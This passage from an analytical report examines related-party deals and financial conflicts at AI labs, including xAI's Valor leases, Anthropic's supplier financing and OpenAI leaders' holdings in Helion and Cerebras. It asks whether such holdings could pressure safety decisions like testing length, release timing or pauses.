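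Two governance experts criticised the leases when Roytburg asked about them. Nell Minow, who has worked on corporate governance for four decades, called them the worst related-party deal she had seen. Robert Willens of Columbia Business School noticed that SpaceX said its terms with Tesla were no less favourable than an unrelated company would have offered, but gave no such assurance about Valor. Lawyers draft such disclosures carefully, so the omission is a good reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence of what another lender would have charged.

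SpaceX reported $66 million of related-party interest for 2025, and its only related-party debt at the end of the year was the roughly $4.5 billion owed to Valor. The first deal closed in November, so the interest covered one to two months, which implies that Valor charged an annual rate of very roughly 9 to 18 per cent. xAI was then paying 12.5 per cent on its own notes, so the first lease may have been normal for such a weak borrower. By the time of the April lease, SpaceX could borrow at under 5 per cent, though for a shorter term, so a director protecting SpaceX's money would have asked why xAI still needed Valor.

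SpaceX did not disclose whether Gracias recused himself from the board's decision. This matters most for the April lease, because xAI was still a separate company when it signed the other two leases, and SpaceX's board may have had no vote on them.

### The chips meant for Tesla

Musk can also move value between his companies without a sale. CNBC reported in June 2024, citing internal Nvidia emails, that he had told Nvidia to send X 12,000 AI processors reserved for Tesla. In exchange, Tesla would get chips that X had ordered for later delivery. CNBC valued the delayed chips at more than $500 million. The change helped xAI because it was already working closely with X.

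Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. If that is true, the delay did little harm to Tesla's own AI work. But the chips were scarce, and an early place in the queue was worth money. A chief executive with no stake in X would have asked X to pay Tesla for that place.

That same month a pension fund and two other Tesla shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware on the company's behalf. They alleged that he had set up xAI as a competitor to Tesla's own AI business and moved staff and chips to it, and that the directors had let him. They asked the court to order him to give Tesla his xAI shares. Musk had lent their claim some support in January 2024, when he wrote that he would rather build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25 per cent of its votes.

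The Verge Today's account of SpaceX's filing cited a 2024 suit by Tesla shareholders as an example of investor opposition. It is unclear how far the case has progressed. SpaceX's purchase of xAI has also complicated the remedy, since a court would now have to work out which SpaceX shares, or how much money, correspond to the old xAI stake.

SpaceX's shareholders would struggle to bring a similar claim. Under its charter, SpaceX gives up its right to certain business opportunities that come to Musk and lets him own competing businesses, Electrek reported. Shareholders must also take disputes to arbitration, and SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where the law on conflicted deals differs from Delaware's.

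### Did investors accept this?

SpaceX disclosed these arrangements in the prospectus for its share offering and warned that it might resolve its directors' conflicts in ways that were not in shareholders' best interests. Investors who bought shares anyway may have thought Musk's control was worth the risk. His companies' engineering overlaps, and they can share batteries, chips and designs without months of negotiation. SpaceX said that xAI brought its first large computing cluster online in 122 days.

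The warning to SpaceX's buyers is a good answer to a complaint from a professional fund manager who bought at $135, but a weaker one to people who own SpaceX through an index fund. Nasdaq changed its rules in March 2026 so that a large newly listed company could join the Nasdaq 100 after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index have to buy its members whatever their managers think of the governance. The warning also doesn't answer complaints from Tesla's shareholders, who may have invested before xAI existed.

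SpaceX also reserved 5 per cent of the offering for certain employees and others, who could include business contacts and executives' friends and families. These shares were worth about $3.75 billion at the offering price, and the recipients could sell them immediately, according to Tully (2026) in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing*. The recipients paid the same price as other buyers in the offering, so the benefit was access to shares they could sell at a profit if the price rose on the first day.

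### Since the listing

SpaceX has put more money into AI since June. Its first quarterly report as a public company showed a sharp rise in AI spending and a loss of $541 million, less than half what analysts had expected (Fortune, 2026). Revenue rose by more than 90 per cent to $7.8 billion.

It is also becoming more entangled with Tesla. Musk announced a joint chip-making project called Terafab in March 2026, but as of May the two companies had agreed only on a general framework, with no financial terms and no decision on who would own the designs. By July, Tesla was reporting progress on construction and equipment purchases for a Terafab plant in Austin, according to S&P Global. Unless the companies have settled the terms since May, Tesla is spending money before it knows what it will get in return. That would normally weaken its bargaining position, because it is harder to withdraw from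 a project after starting to build the plant.

When an analyst asked Musk in July about a possible merger between Tesla and SpaceX, he said there was "more and more overlap, especially with Terafab". Tully estimated in June that, at the two companies' market values, SpaceX's shareholders would give up around 45 per cent of their company in such a deal. Musk would gain from a price that favoured SpaceX, because he owns a larger share of it than of Tesla. Tesla's shareholders faced a similar conflict of interest in 2016, when Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar company Musk chaired.

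### Who could object to a safety decision at xAI?

If xAI's safety staff wanted another month to test a new version of Grok and Musk wanted to release it now, SpaceX's directors could side with the staff, but Musk could then replace most of them. Gracias would be unlikely to lead the opposition because he is Musk's friend and has large interests in SpaceX. He also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq does not require a majority of SpaceX's board to be independent, because Musk controls the company.

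SpaceX's outside shareholders together hold about 16 per cent of the votes. One of them is Tesla, but it owns less than 1 per cent of SpaceX, and Musk is Tesla's chief executive. The banks behind the $20 billion loan set limits on debt and asset sales, which would give them little say over how xAI tests a model. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX and can end the rental on 90 days' notice, but it is a competitor with no authority over Grok.

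The leases could add some pressure on xAI to release models early. Its payments to Valor averaged about $430 million a month at the start of 2026, and they would continue while xAI ran more tests on a finished model. But SpaceX can use the chips for other work or rent spare capacity to other companies, so a delay wouldn't necessarily leave them idle. The disclosures about Tesla and Valor cover prices, debts and votes, and contain no evidence that either relationship has changed how xAI tests or releases Grok.

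Musk's control could also make caution easier. Impatient investors could not dismiss him for holding a model back for a year, but they might dismiss a chief executive with few votes. Staff who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade him. If they failed, they could resign, speak publicly or go to a regulator, but none of those would necessarily stop it.

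## What dealings do Anthropic and other labs have with insiders and investors?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. Both sit on its seven-member board, which Daniela chairs. In January 2025 Anthropic hired Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, to help develop its safety strategy. It did not announce the appointment, which Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the following month.

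Karnofsky is a related party because he is one director's husband and another's brother-in-law, so Item 404 covers his pay if it exceeds $120,000. His role matters more than his salary. He works on safety strategy, where a lab needs people who will tell its leaders to wait, and his wife is Anthropic's president. Colleagues may be reluctant to criticise his work in front of her, but he can also raise a concern with her at home, which few safety researchers can do. Disclosing his pay would not reveal either effect.

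Dario Amodei also votes shares owned by two charities, under two proxies that the charities cannot revoke. The proxies are exhibits to Anthropic's S-1, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). They give Amodei votes but no profit from the shares. They probably add little to his power, because a company belonging to the seven co-founders already holds 50.1 per cent of the general vote. They would matter mainly in a vote that needed more than a bare majority or the separate approval of ordinary shareholders.

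The public knows much less about what Anthropic's leaders own outside the lab than about Altman's holdings, because no trial has forced them to list it. That doesn't mean they own little. Item 404 would not necessarily reveal these holdings, because Anthropic's largest suppliers are worth so much that no director is likely to own enough of one to reach the rule's 10 per cent threshold. The rule also doesn't cover close friendships. Both gaps in the rule apply equally to OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's parent, Alphabet.

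### How a supplier can fund a lab, sell to it and book a gain

Much larger sums pass between Anthropic and the investors that are also its suppliers. In a hypothetical deal of this kind, a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it renting the cloud company's computers, which cost $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and a $4 billion profit. Other investors then buy new shares in the lab at twice the original price, so the cloud company writes up its own shares from $10 billion to $20 billion. Its accounts now show $14 billion of gains, although it has $6 billion less cash than before and has sold none of its shares.

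Critics call this circular financing. They worry that the supplier is partly paying for its own sales, which then overstate the demand for AI. If the lab fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a large customer. *Meet Your Overlords* (Roach, 2026) notes that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed circular financing in a November 2026 speech on the financial risks of the AI build-out.

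The criticism fitted Anthropic better in early 2025 than it does now. In the first half of that year, the lab spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors had to cover the difference. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts those costs at 55 per cent of revenue a year later. Customers could now cover all of these costs, although some are the suppliers themselves, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft all buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products.

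Amazon's gains show how valuable the shares can become. It booked a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes an Amazon filing that reported a further gain of about $50.5 billion in the second quarter. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion. *Adding it Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), points out that Amazon valued its position at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with it by 2036.

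Amazon therefore has more at stake in Anthropic's share price than in the computing contract. The reverse is true of Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic. Broadcom bought $1 billion of shares in November 2026, but its lease provides for about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, so it mainly needs Anthropic to keep taking its equipment and paying for it.

Part of Amazon's gain appears in Anthropic's accounts as a loss. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of notes that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. As the shares became more valuable, so did Anthropic's debt to Amazon, and Anthropic recorded $94.3 billion of non-cash charges in nine months. The two companies' valuations of these notes on 30 September differed by $15.7 billion. Paper gains like these can affect a company's behaviour, but they are a poor measure of how much money has changed hands.

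### What Anthropic has agreed to

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that seven chip and cloud companies had bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion, AMD bought $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a TSMC subsidiary bought the rest. They paid $83 a share, the same as the public, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic sold them the shares cheaply.

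The computing contracts are harder to judge because Anthropic redacted the chip prices in the exhibits, as the law allows for confidential terms that a company considers immaterial. The main amounts are public, and the table lists them for four suppliers that also provide financing.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Finance still available | What the finance depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
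| Google | At least $121.3 billion by 2033 | $10 billion | Revenue targets and conditions in other computing contracts |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by 2036 | Up to $15 billion | Computing capacity milestones |
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Up to $42 billion in notes | Rent due on leased chips |
| AMD | Payment for chips under a supply agreement | Up to $2.5 billion | Delivery and deployment of the chips |

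Anthropic must pay the Google and Amazon minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity. A similar contract with Microsoft adds at least $47.2 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Zinner found that Anthropic can end these three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, though Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

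An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee every quarter, and Anthropic can postpone payment by covering the fee with a note instead of cash. The note normally carries 9 per cent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. At that rate, a $1 billion debt would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Notes issued during the contract's "Breach Period" carry 13 per cent. The notes do not give Anthropic cash to spend on salaries or safety research.

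The agreement took effect in March 2026, months before Broadcom bought its shares in the offering. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that an October account of the filing did not name Broadcom among the equity investors. Broadcom was therefore probably an outsider when it negotiated the notes, so favouritism towards an owner is unlikely to explain the interest rate.

Amazon funds Anthropic in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches "commercial milestones". The S-1 shows that these milestones concern computing capacity. The contract also caps Amazon's ownership at 12 per cent. Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the outstanding shares after the listing, so the cap presumably uses a broader count. Without the cap, Amazon would have held 23.6 per cent. Google, whose cap is 14.99 per cent, held 13.4 per cent.

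SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, sells computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, and its monthly payments should reach about $3.1 billion when all the capacity arrives in December 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a much lower figure of $1.25 billion a month from SpaceX's prospectus. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

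Musk could therefore withdraw a large part of a competitor's computing power in about three months, but SpaceX would lose a great deal of revenue. SpaceX earned $5.0 billion, or 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, from a customer it calls Customer B, which Bloomberg reported is Anthropic. The arrangement gives each company some protection against the other, but Anthropic's payments also help fund the company that makes Grok.

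### Could Anthropic afford to slow down?

The financial effect of slowing down would depend on what Anthropic slowed. If it held back a finished model for three more months of tests, its existing models would continue to bring in revenue, and none of the disclosed funding conditions is tied to the release of a particular model. Withdrawing a popular model from sale would reduce revenue, and if revenue fell below the targets in Google's agreement, Google could defer its money. If Anthropic instead trained fewer large models and turned down new chips, it could miss the milestones for Amazon's and AMD's money.

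Up to $27.5 billion of funding from Google, Amazon and AMD now depends on such conditions. Anthropic could probably do without that money for a while, and a delay of a few months would not bankrupt it. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in the October filing, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Those sums total more than three times the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027, before subtracting any spending since the first figure.

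A delay would still be expensive, because most of the computing bill stays the same when sales fall. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion, spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, and made an operating loss of $567 million. If a delay had reduced revenue by 10 per cent and costs had stayed the same, the loss would have been about $2.3 billion. Growth makes these contracts look cheap because it spreads the same bill over more sales, and a slowdown has the opposite effect.

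A pause of a year or two would be much harder. Anthropic's total commitments are roughly $900 billion, more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to grow a great deal to afford them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that about $213.8 billion of a total then put at $895.4 billion was conditional or open to cancellation. But nearly all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027, so cancelling it would save little in the first year of a pause. Ending the SpaceX contracts would save money sooner.

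These terms give Anthropic a reason to avoid a long slowdown, but they don't show that it has ever rushed a safety decision. If Anthropic shortened its tests just before a revenue deadline it was likely to miss, the terms would be a plausible explanation. Outsiders can't check for this by comparing the dates of its revenue targets and releases, because Anthropic blacked out the targets. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them, which makes this kind of pressure less likely so far.

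It would also be hard to separate the suppliers' influence from the effect of competition. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators whether or not other labs do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. The company would worry about falling behind OpenAI and Google even if it had no debts. The contracts add to that pressure because a lab that falls behind still has to pay for the computers it ordered.

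The suppliers don't all want Anthropic to move fast, either. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have competing models, and a delay at Anthropic might help them win customers. Google would lose money on its Anthropic shares but might gain through its own model, Gemini. The net effect would depend on how many of Anthropic's customers switched to Google.

### The case for taking suppliers' money

A defender of these deals can argue that the same capital pays for safety work. Training the most capable models takes more computing power than a charity or university could afford, and a lab that wants to study the risks of those models needs access to them and computing power to test them. Without investment from Amazon and Google, Anthropic might have had less to spend on safety and less influence over how the industry behaves.

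That is a good argument for raising the money but a weaker one for accepting revenue targets, since safety research would benefit just as much from money without them. Anthropic can now raise money without targets. Zinner points out that $12.5 billion of the November share purchases, from Google and AMD, replaced funding that would otherwise have come later and with conditions. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's build-out that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. If so, Anthropic should be able to refuse conditions that would make caution costly.

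Amazon and Google also have limited influence as suppliers because their stakes carry no votes, so they cannot use them to remove a director who delays a release. Suppliers still have contractual rights over money, deliveries and unpaid rent. But Zinner points out that a supplier may hold such rights without ever having used them to pressure Anthropic.

Having several suppliers also helps. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and says it manages them as a single pool. A supplier's threat to withhold chips would be less serious if Anthropic could move the work elsewhere. Moving it would take time, though, and Anthropic has been buying extra short-term capacity at higher prices because demand has exceeded its long-term supply.

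### Why the disclosure rules can miss these deals

Amazon and Google are suppliers to Anthropic and each own more than a tenth of it, but the parts of the prospectus meant to disclose related-party transactions don't cover their contracts. Cape Fear Advisors explain that Anthropic defines its principal holders and related persons by voting securities, while Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which limit their influence.

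Investors can still find the amounts elsewhere in the prospectus and its exhibits, but they lose the description of how the company approves such deals, which Item 404 requires only for deals with related parties. That rule doesn't require Anthropic to say whether directors with no ties to Amazon compared Amazon's prices with a competitor's.

The suppliers' own reports often add little. Cape Fear Advisors found 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but both sides named each other in their 2026 filings in only four of them. Alphabet reported a $20 billion commitment to "a private company" that it did not name. The amount matches the further financing that Google had promised Anthropic.

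OpenAI's draft S-1 is still confidential, so outsiders cannot inspect its contracts in the same way. Any figure for the share of OpenAI's spending that goes to related parties would need careful reading. A lab whose suppliers hold voting shares could report that most of its spending goes to related parties, while a lab with identical contracts could report almost none if its suppliers' shares were non-voting. Accountants might classify the same supplier differently because they look for influence over the deal.

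OpenAI has the right to a stake in its supplier Cerebras, whereas suppliers usually own stakes in labs. Anthropic's suppliers gain when Anthropic buys more from them. Under the Cerebras deal, OpenAI can also gain from its own purchases, which gives it another reason to keep expanding.

### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. He kept his seat on Scale's board, so he has a conflict of interest whenever Meta buys more data from Scale, and any Scale shares he still owns would make the conflict stronger. Meta's stake limits the harm if it overpays, since it owns nearly half of whatever Scale gains. The deal also created a problem for Scale's other customers, some of them Meta's competitors, because their orders could reveal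 what they were training their models to do. Item 404 would cover Wang's interest only if Meta treats him as an executive officer, even though he runs the part of the company where the safety decisions arise.

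## How could an outside holding change a safety decision?

An outside holding gives a leader a financial reason to prefer one safety decision to another only if the choice would affect the holding's value. If delaying a model by a month would not change Helion's value, Altman's stake in Helion gives him no reason to avoid the delay. The size of the incentive is roughly the value of the stake multiplied by the percentage by which the decision would change it. By that measure, a $1 billion stake that would gain 1 per cent creates the same incentive as a $10 million stake that would double.

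A holding can also work indirectly, through the contracts a lab signs, what its directors know and who is willing to object.

### Choosing a less secure supplier

An outside holding could change how a lab secures its models. Suppose two companies offer to run the models on their machines. The first has better protection against hackers, and the lab's chief executive owns part of the second. If the lab picks the second company at a fair price, the lab's owners lose nothing on the contract, but a thief has a better chance of stealing the models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy.

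An outside holding matters to model security only if the supplier handles the models. Helion would sell OpenAI electricity and have no access to the model weights, so a failure at Helion might delay OpenAI's work but wouldn't expose its models. Cerebras, by contrast, will host the computers it provides, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). Its security therefore affects OpenAI's. OpenAI said it made the deal to get faster responses, and Bloomberg's report doesn't suggest that Cerebras is less secure than its rivals.

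### Making a later pause expensive

A leader with a stake in a supplier might favour a contract that is larger, longer or harder to cancel than the lab needs. Suppose this adds $2 billion a year in payments that the lab cannot cancel. If the directors later consider halting training for six months, the halt would waste an extra $1 billion. The lab would still owe the money even if the leader had since sold the stake or had stayed out of the original vote.

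AI contracts can make it expensive for a lab to pause, but the known holdings of lab leaders explain little of this problem. OpenAI has $665 billion of purchase commitments for chips, energy and data centres, according to draft S-1 figures reported by The Information and repeated by Wallstreetcn. The Cerebras contract, at a little over $20 billion, is about 3 per cent of that. Even if OpenAI had signed it purely to please Altman, which no evidence suggests, the other commitments would still make a pause expensive. Anthropic has a similar problem with its roughly $900 billion of commitments, though its leaders have no known stakes in the suppliers.

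The Helion agreement adds even less pressure, because it gives OpenAI a right to buy power that OpenAI could leave unused if it paused. Large deliveries are also years away. Helion's first commercial plant should generate 50 megawatts when it opens in 2028, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round* (2026). OpenAI's right covers up to 50 gigawatts by 2035, a thousand times as much.

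xAI's leases with Valor fit the description better, since the payments continue while xAI tests a model and Valor's founder sits on SpaceX's board. But he is a director of the parent company and does not run the lab.

### Timing a release to help another company

If a chip supplier is about to raise money, the successful launch of an AI model that runs on its chips might persuade investors to pay more for its shares. A lab leader who owns part of the supplier would then have a reason to cut testing short and launch the model before the funding round closes.

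Investors watch OpenAI's choices closely. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI launched an "Ultrafast" mode for its GPT-6.1 Sol model on Nvidia's chips instead of Cerebras's, and Cerebras's shares fell 20 per cent in a week, according to 杨's *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*. Altman then called Cerebras a "close partner" in a social media post. The next Monday the shares rose by as much as 9.5 per cent, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026).

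The fall shows that a product decision at OpenAI can greatly change the value of a leader's outside holding. But investors were reacting to the choice of chip, and the launch date seems to have played no part. The choice went against Altman's interest as a Cerebras shareholder. That is only weak evidence that he was impartial, because his stake is so small that the fall probably cost him no more than a few million dollars.

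The recovery is a reason to doubt that leaders would often rush a release for this purpose. A leader who wants to help another company can praise it in public, which is quick and needs nobody's approval. Cutting a test short, by contrast, means overruling the people who run it and risking an embarrassing failure.

### Limiting what the board knows

Directors who don't know about a holding cannot take it into account when they weigh a leader's advice. Some of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023 felt that, without proper disclosures, they could not assess how he might gain from OpenAI's deals, according to Business Today's account of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting.

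Their complaint was about deals, but boards also depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about safety. A chief executive who wants to avoid questions about a supplier might not mention a security breach there. The directors could then approve a release on that supplier's machines without knowing that hackers had recently broken into them.

Staff may also write less down without anyone telling them to. The OpenAI employees who avoided the internal channel about Helion were worried about a lawsuit, and avoiding it was a sensible precaution. If engineers became equally reluctant to record doubts about a supplier's security, the board would have less information.

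### Giving colleagues a share

A leader can let colleagues share in personal investments, or help them buy into promising start-ups early. Those colleagues may then be slower to oppose the leader, including on whether to release a model, even if nobody asks them for loyalty. Musk's lawyers made this argument about Greg Brockman's share of Altman's family fund, Khaleej Times reported.

Brockman's OpenAI shares complicate the argument because they give him a strong financial reason to resist decisions that would hurt OpenAI's owners. If he thought one of Altman's decisions would reduce OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, opposing it would save him about $300 million, or 30 times the original value of the interest in the family fund. But this incentive doesn't extend to resisting a release that would raise OpenAI's value and endanger other people.

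### Helion and Cerebras in numbers

Altman's stake in Helion was worth about $1.65 billion when the company was valued at $5.4 billion, so he owned about 30.6 per cent. At the $35 billion valuation in the proposed funding round, his stake would have been worth about $10.7 billion, or about $10.4 billion if that valuation included the new investors' $1 billion. Either way, he would have gained around $9 billion on paper, roughly $18 for every dollar of the $500 million or so that OpenAI was to invest in the round.

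His stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. If the $10 billion contract that Molo raised in court had made Cerebras ten times as valuable, he would have gained $28.8 million. The contract was 20 times as large as the proposed Helion investment, but his gain would have been about 300 times smaller.

At the end of November 2026, Cerebras shares were about 46 per cent below their $185 offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026). They rose to about $126 the next morning, after Cerebras announced a partnership with Nvidia. At that price, Altman's stake had grown to only about $4.9 million, if each share was worth about $82 at the end of 2025, as the prospectus implies.

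The size of a deal is therefore a bad measure of the size of a conflict of interest. A rule that ranked contracts by price would put Cerebras far ahead of Helion. Yet a $9 billion gain on Helion would have more than tripled Altman's estimated $4 billion fortune, while even a tenfold rise in Cerebras would have added less than 1 per cent. A better rule would be based on how much the leader owns, how much the deal could change the value of that holding, and how large that change is compared with the rest of the leader's wealth.

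Helion is by far the larger financial conflict, but Cerebras's work has more to do with the security of OpenAI's models, so this better measure still doesn't show which deals endanger anyone.

### Testing the argument

An outside holding can directly change a safety decision only if the lab's choices can affect the holding's value. The Cerebras sell-off suggests they can, and so does the fact that Helion has cited its OpenAI contract to prospective investors.

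The safety decision must also affect the holding's value, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Large contracts can transform a supplier, but testing a chatbot for another month at OpenAI seems unlikely to make a fusion company worth less. A long halt to training, however, would reduce expected demand for chips and electricity, so it would probably hurt suppliers across the industry.

The leader must also be able to influence the decision. A chief executive almost always can, and one who is recused from a power supply contract would still take part in decisions about model releases.

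It is harder to know whether the leader would respond to the incentive. Dina reports that Altman told *Vanity Fair* money used to motivate him a great deal, but there is no more "stuff" he wants. Asked if he does the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true". If so, the size of his holdings may be a poor guide to his behaviour, though people are not very reliable judges of their own motives.

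Finally, everyone who could stop the leader must fail to do so. OpenAI turned down the Helion investment, which is somewhat reassuring, but that proposal had a price and needed formal approval. A leader may not need to ask the board before shortening a round of tests by two weeks.

Most holdings therefore seem unlikely to directly affect a single release, though an effect on a long pause seems more plausible. Indirect effects depend on fewer of these conditions. For example, a contract that makes a pause expensive can influence directors who own no shares in the supplier.

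### Shares in the lab may matter more

A leader's shares in the lab itself often create a much stronger incentive to move fast than outside holdings do, so critics of outside holdings may be worrying about the smaller problem. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion when Brockman disclosed his stake of nearly $30 billion, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI president discloses his $30b stake in the company* (2026). OpenAI has since been in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. At $1.2 trillion, his shares would be worth about $42 billion before dilution, a gain of about $12 billion. Altman would have gained less than that even from the Helion deal that OpenAI rejected.

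The difference is greater for safety decisions. If delaying an important model reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, Brockman would lose about $300 million. For Altman to lose as much through Helion, the delay would have to reduce the value of his roughly $4.6 billion stake by 6.5 per cent, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

This objection is right about the timing of releases, but lab shares also give a leader a reason to avoid disasters. A catastrophic release could bankrupt the lab and make its shares worthless, whereas a chip supplier might lose one customer and sell to others. A leader can also own both kinds of shares. Brockman's OpenAI shares are worth more than his shares in Helion and Cerebras, which probably matter less to his decisions about releases but still aren't harmless.

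Lab shares give limited protection against unsafe decisions, because an owner can lose no more than the shares are worth, however much harm the model does to other people. If a release had a 1 per cent chance of destroying the lab and would otherwise raise its value by 5 per cent, an owner who cared only about money would go ahead.

### Would a leader without lab shares find it easier to stop?

According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's investors were worried in 2024 that Altman had no equity, and Bloomberg reported that the company was considering giving him 7 per cent. He said there were no current plans to do so. At an $852 billion valuation, and ignoring dilution, that stake would now be worth about $60 billion, about 13 times as much as his stake in Helion. The shares would have brought his interests closer to the investors', but he would also have personally lost far more money from any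 costly delay.

Altman's recent behaviour offers some support for the idea that he is freer without shares in OpenAI. Ma (2026) reports in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that in September 2026 he ruled out a stock market listing that year and said he was happy to delay it for the sake of safety. He also said that OpenAI had discussed pausing at new levels of capability, and that it must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". A chief executive with $60 billion in shares might have been more reluctant to make these statements.

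But Altman had other reasons to delay OpenAI's listing. The *New York Times* had reported in June that the company was leaning towards a delay because SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply soon after it listed. A public filing would also bring more scrutiny of Altman's investments. And postponing a listing is not a safety decision, since OpenAI can train and release models just as quickly while it is private.

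Leaders with very different finances have also called for caution. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Altman and Musk later backed his call for a slowdown, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), although Musk owns almost half of SpaceX. Each of them can support a slowdown that applies to everyone without accepting what they would lose by stopping alone, so only an actual slowdown would show whose finances had been holding them back.

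The larger problem is that Altman isn't diversified in the way the argument requires. Well over half of his wealth is in companies that deal with OpenAI, and Helion, his largest known holding, hopes to sell power to data centres. A long pause in AI development could shrink that market. A leader whose savings were in government bonds would be much freer to stop development.

### Most supplier choices don't matter for safety

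If a leader owned shares in the companies that sold a lab its office furniture, payroll software or electricity, it would make no difference to the safety of the lab's models. OpenAI could overpay Stripe for payment processing for years without releasing a model too early. A critic who treats every such deal as a threat to safety will be wrong about most of them and may be easier to dismiss when they are right.

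A leader's stake in a supplier matters to safety decisions when the supplier holds the model's weights, can see what the lab is training, tests the lab's models, or has a contract so large and firm that it would influence a decision to stop. A stake in a testing company would deserve particular attention, even if the contract was tiny, because the leader might be reluctant to criticise the company's work. Many small commitments can also together make a pause unaffordable, so a board would need to look at the total as well as at each contract.

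### Is there a documented case?

The trial coverage by GeekWire and Khaleej Times, the House Oversight Committee's letter, and Business Today's account of the *Journal*'s investigation do not document any case in which an AI leader's outside holding changed a safety decision. The committee's letter does not identify any model that OpenAI tested too little or released too soon.

These sources all concern OpenAI, and the people behind them were looking for self-dealing. The sources can't rule out that an outside holding changed a safety decision at OpenAI, let alone at other labs. The SpaceX and Anthropic filings are even less likely to contain such a case, since a prospectus describes contracts and seldom explains why a company released a model on a particular day.

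The jury in *Musk v. Altman* found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The case ended without a ruling on whether his accusations were true, so OpenAI's leaders can't cite the result as proof that their conflicts did no harm.

The Helion proposal is the closest thing to a documented attempt to use a lab's money in a way that would have benefited its leader, but it concerned an investment and OpenAI refused. Other complaints are about haste, not outside holdings. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of irresponsibly developing ever more capable systems. Ma's account of the resignation doesn't mention anyone's investments. Nobody has yet produced evidence about a particular decision that links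 the complaints about haste to those about outside holdings.

### What evidence would show it?

A release shortly before a funding round would not be enough to show that a holding influenced the decision, because funding rounds are so common. If ten of Altman's companies each raised money once every two years, there would be about five rounds a year, and roughly a third of OpenAI's releases would fall in the month before one of those rounds by chance alone. If all of the more than 80 companies in his portfolio raised money at that rate, almost every release would.

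A convincing case that a holding changed a safety decision would start with a plan written before the conflict arose, such as a schedule that gave a model eight weeks of security tests. It would show that the leader knew a supplier they had invested in was about to raise funding, and then cut the tests to four weeks against the advice of the people running them. Messages that mentioned the funding round would be the best evidence of why the leader cut the tests. Without them, an investigator would have to rule out the ordinary explanations, especially a competitor's upcoming model launch or the lab's need for revenue.

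Evidence of how the same leader treated similar models when no holding was at stake would also help. If the leader halved every test, the holding probably made no difference, though routinely halving tests may be a worse problem. For a supplier decision, the evidence would be a security team's ranking of the bidders and a subsequent contract with a low-ranked company that the leader partly owned. For a pause, it would be board papers showing that the directors wanted to pause but decided against it because of payments due under a contract that the leader had championed.

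## Do financial interests bias honest experts?

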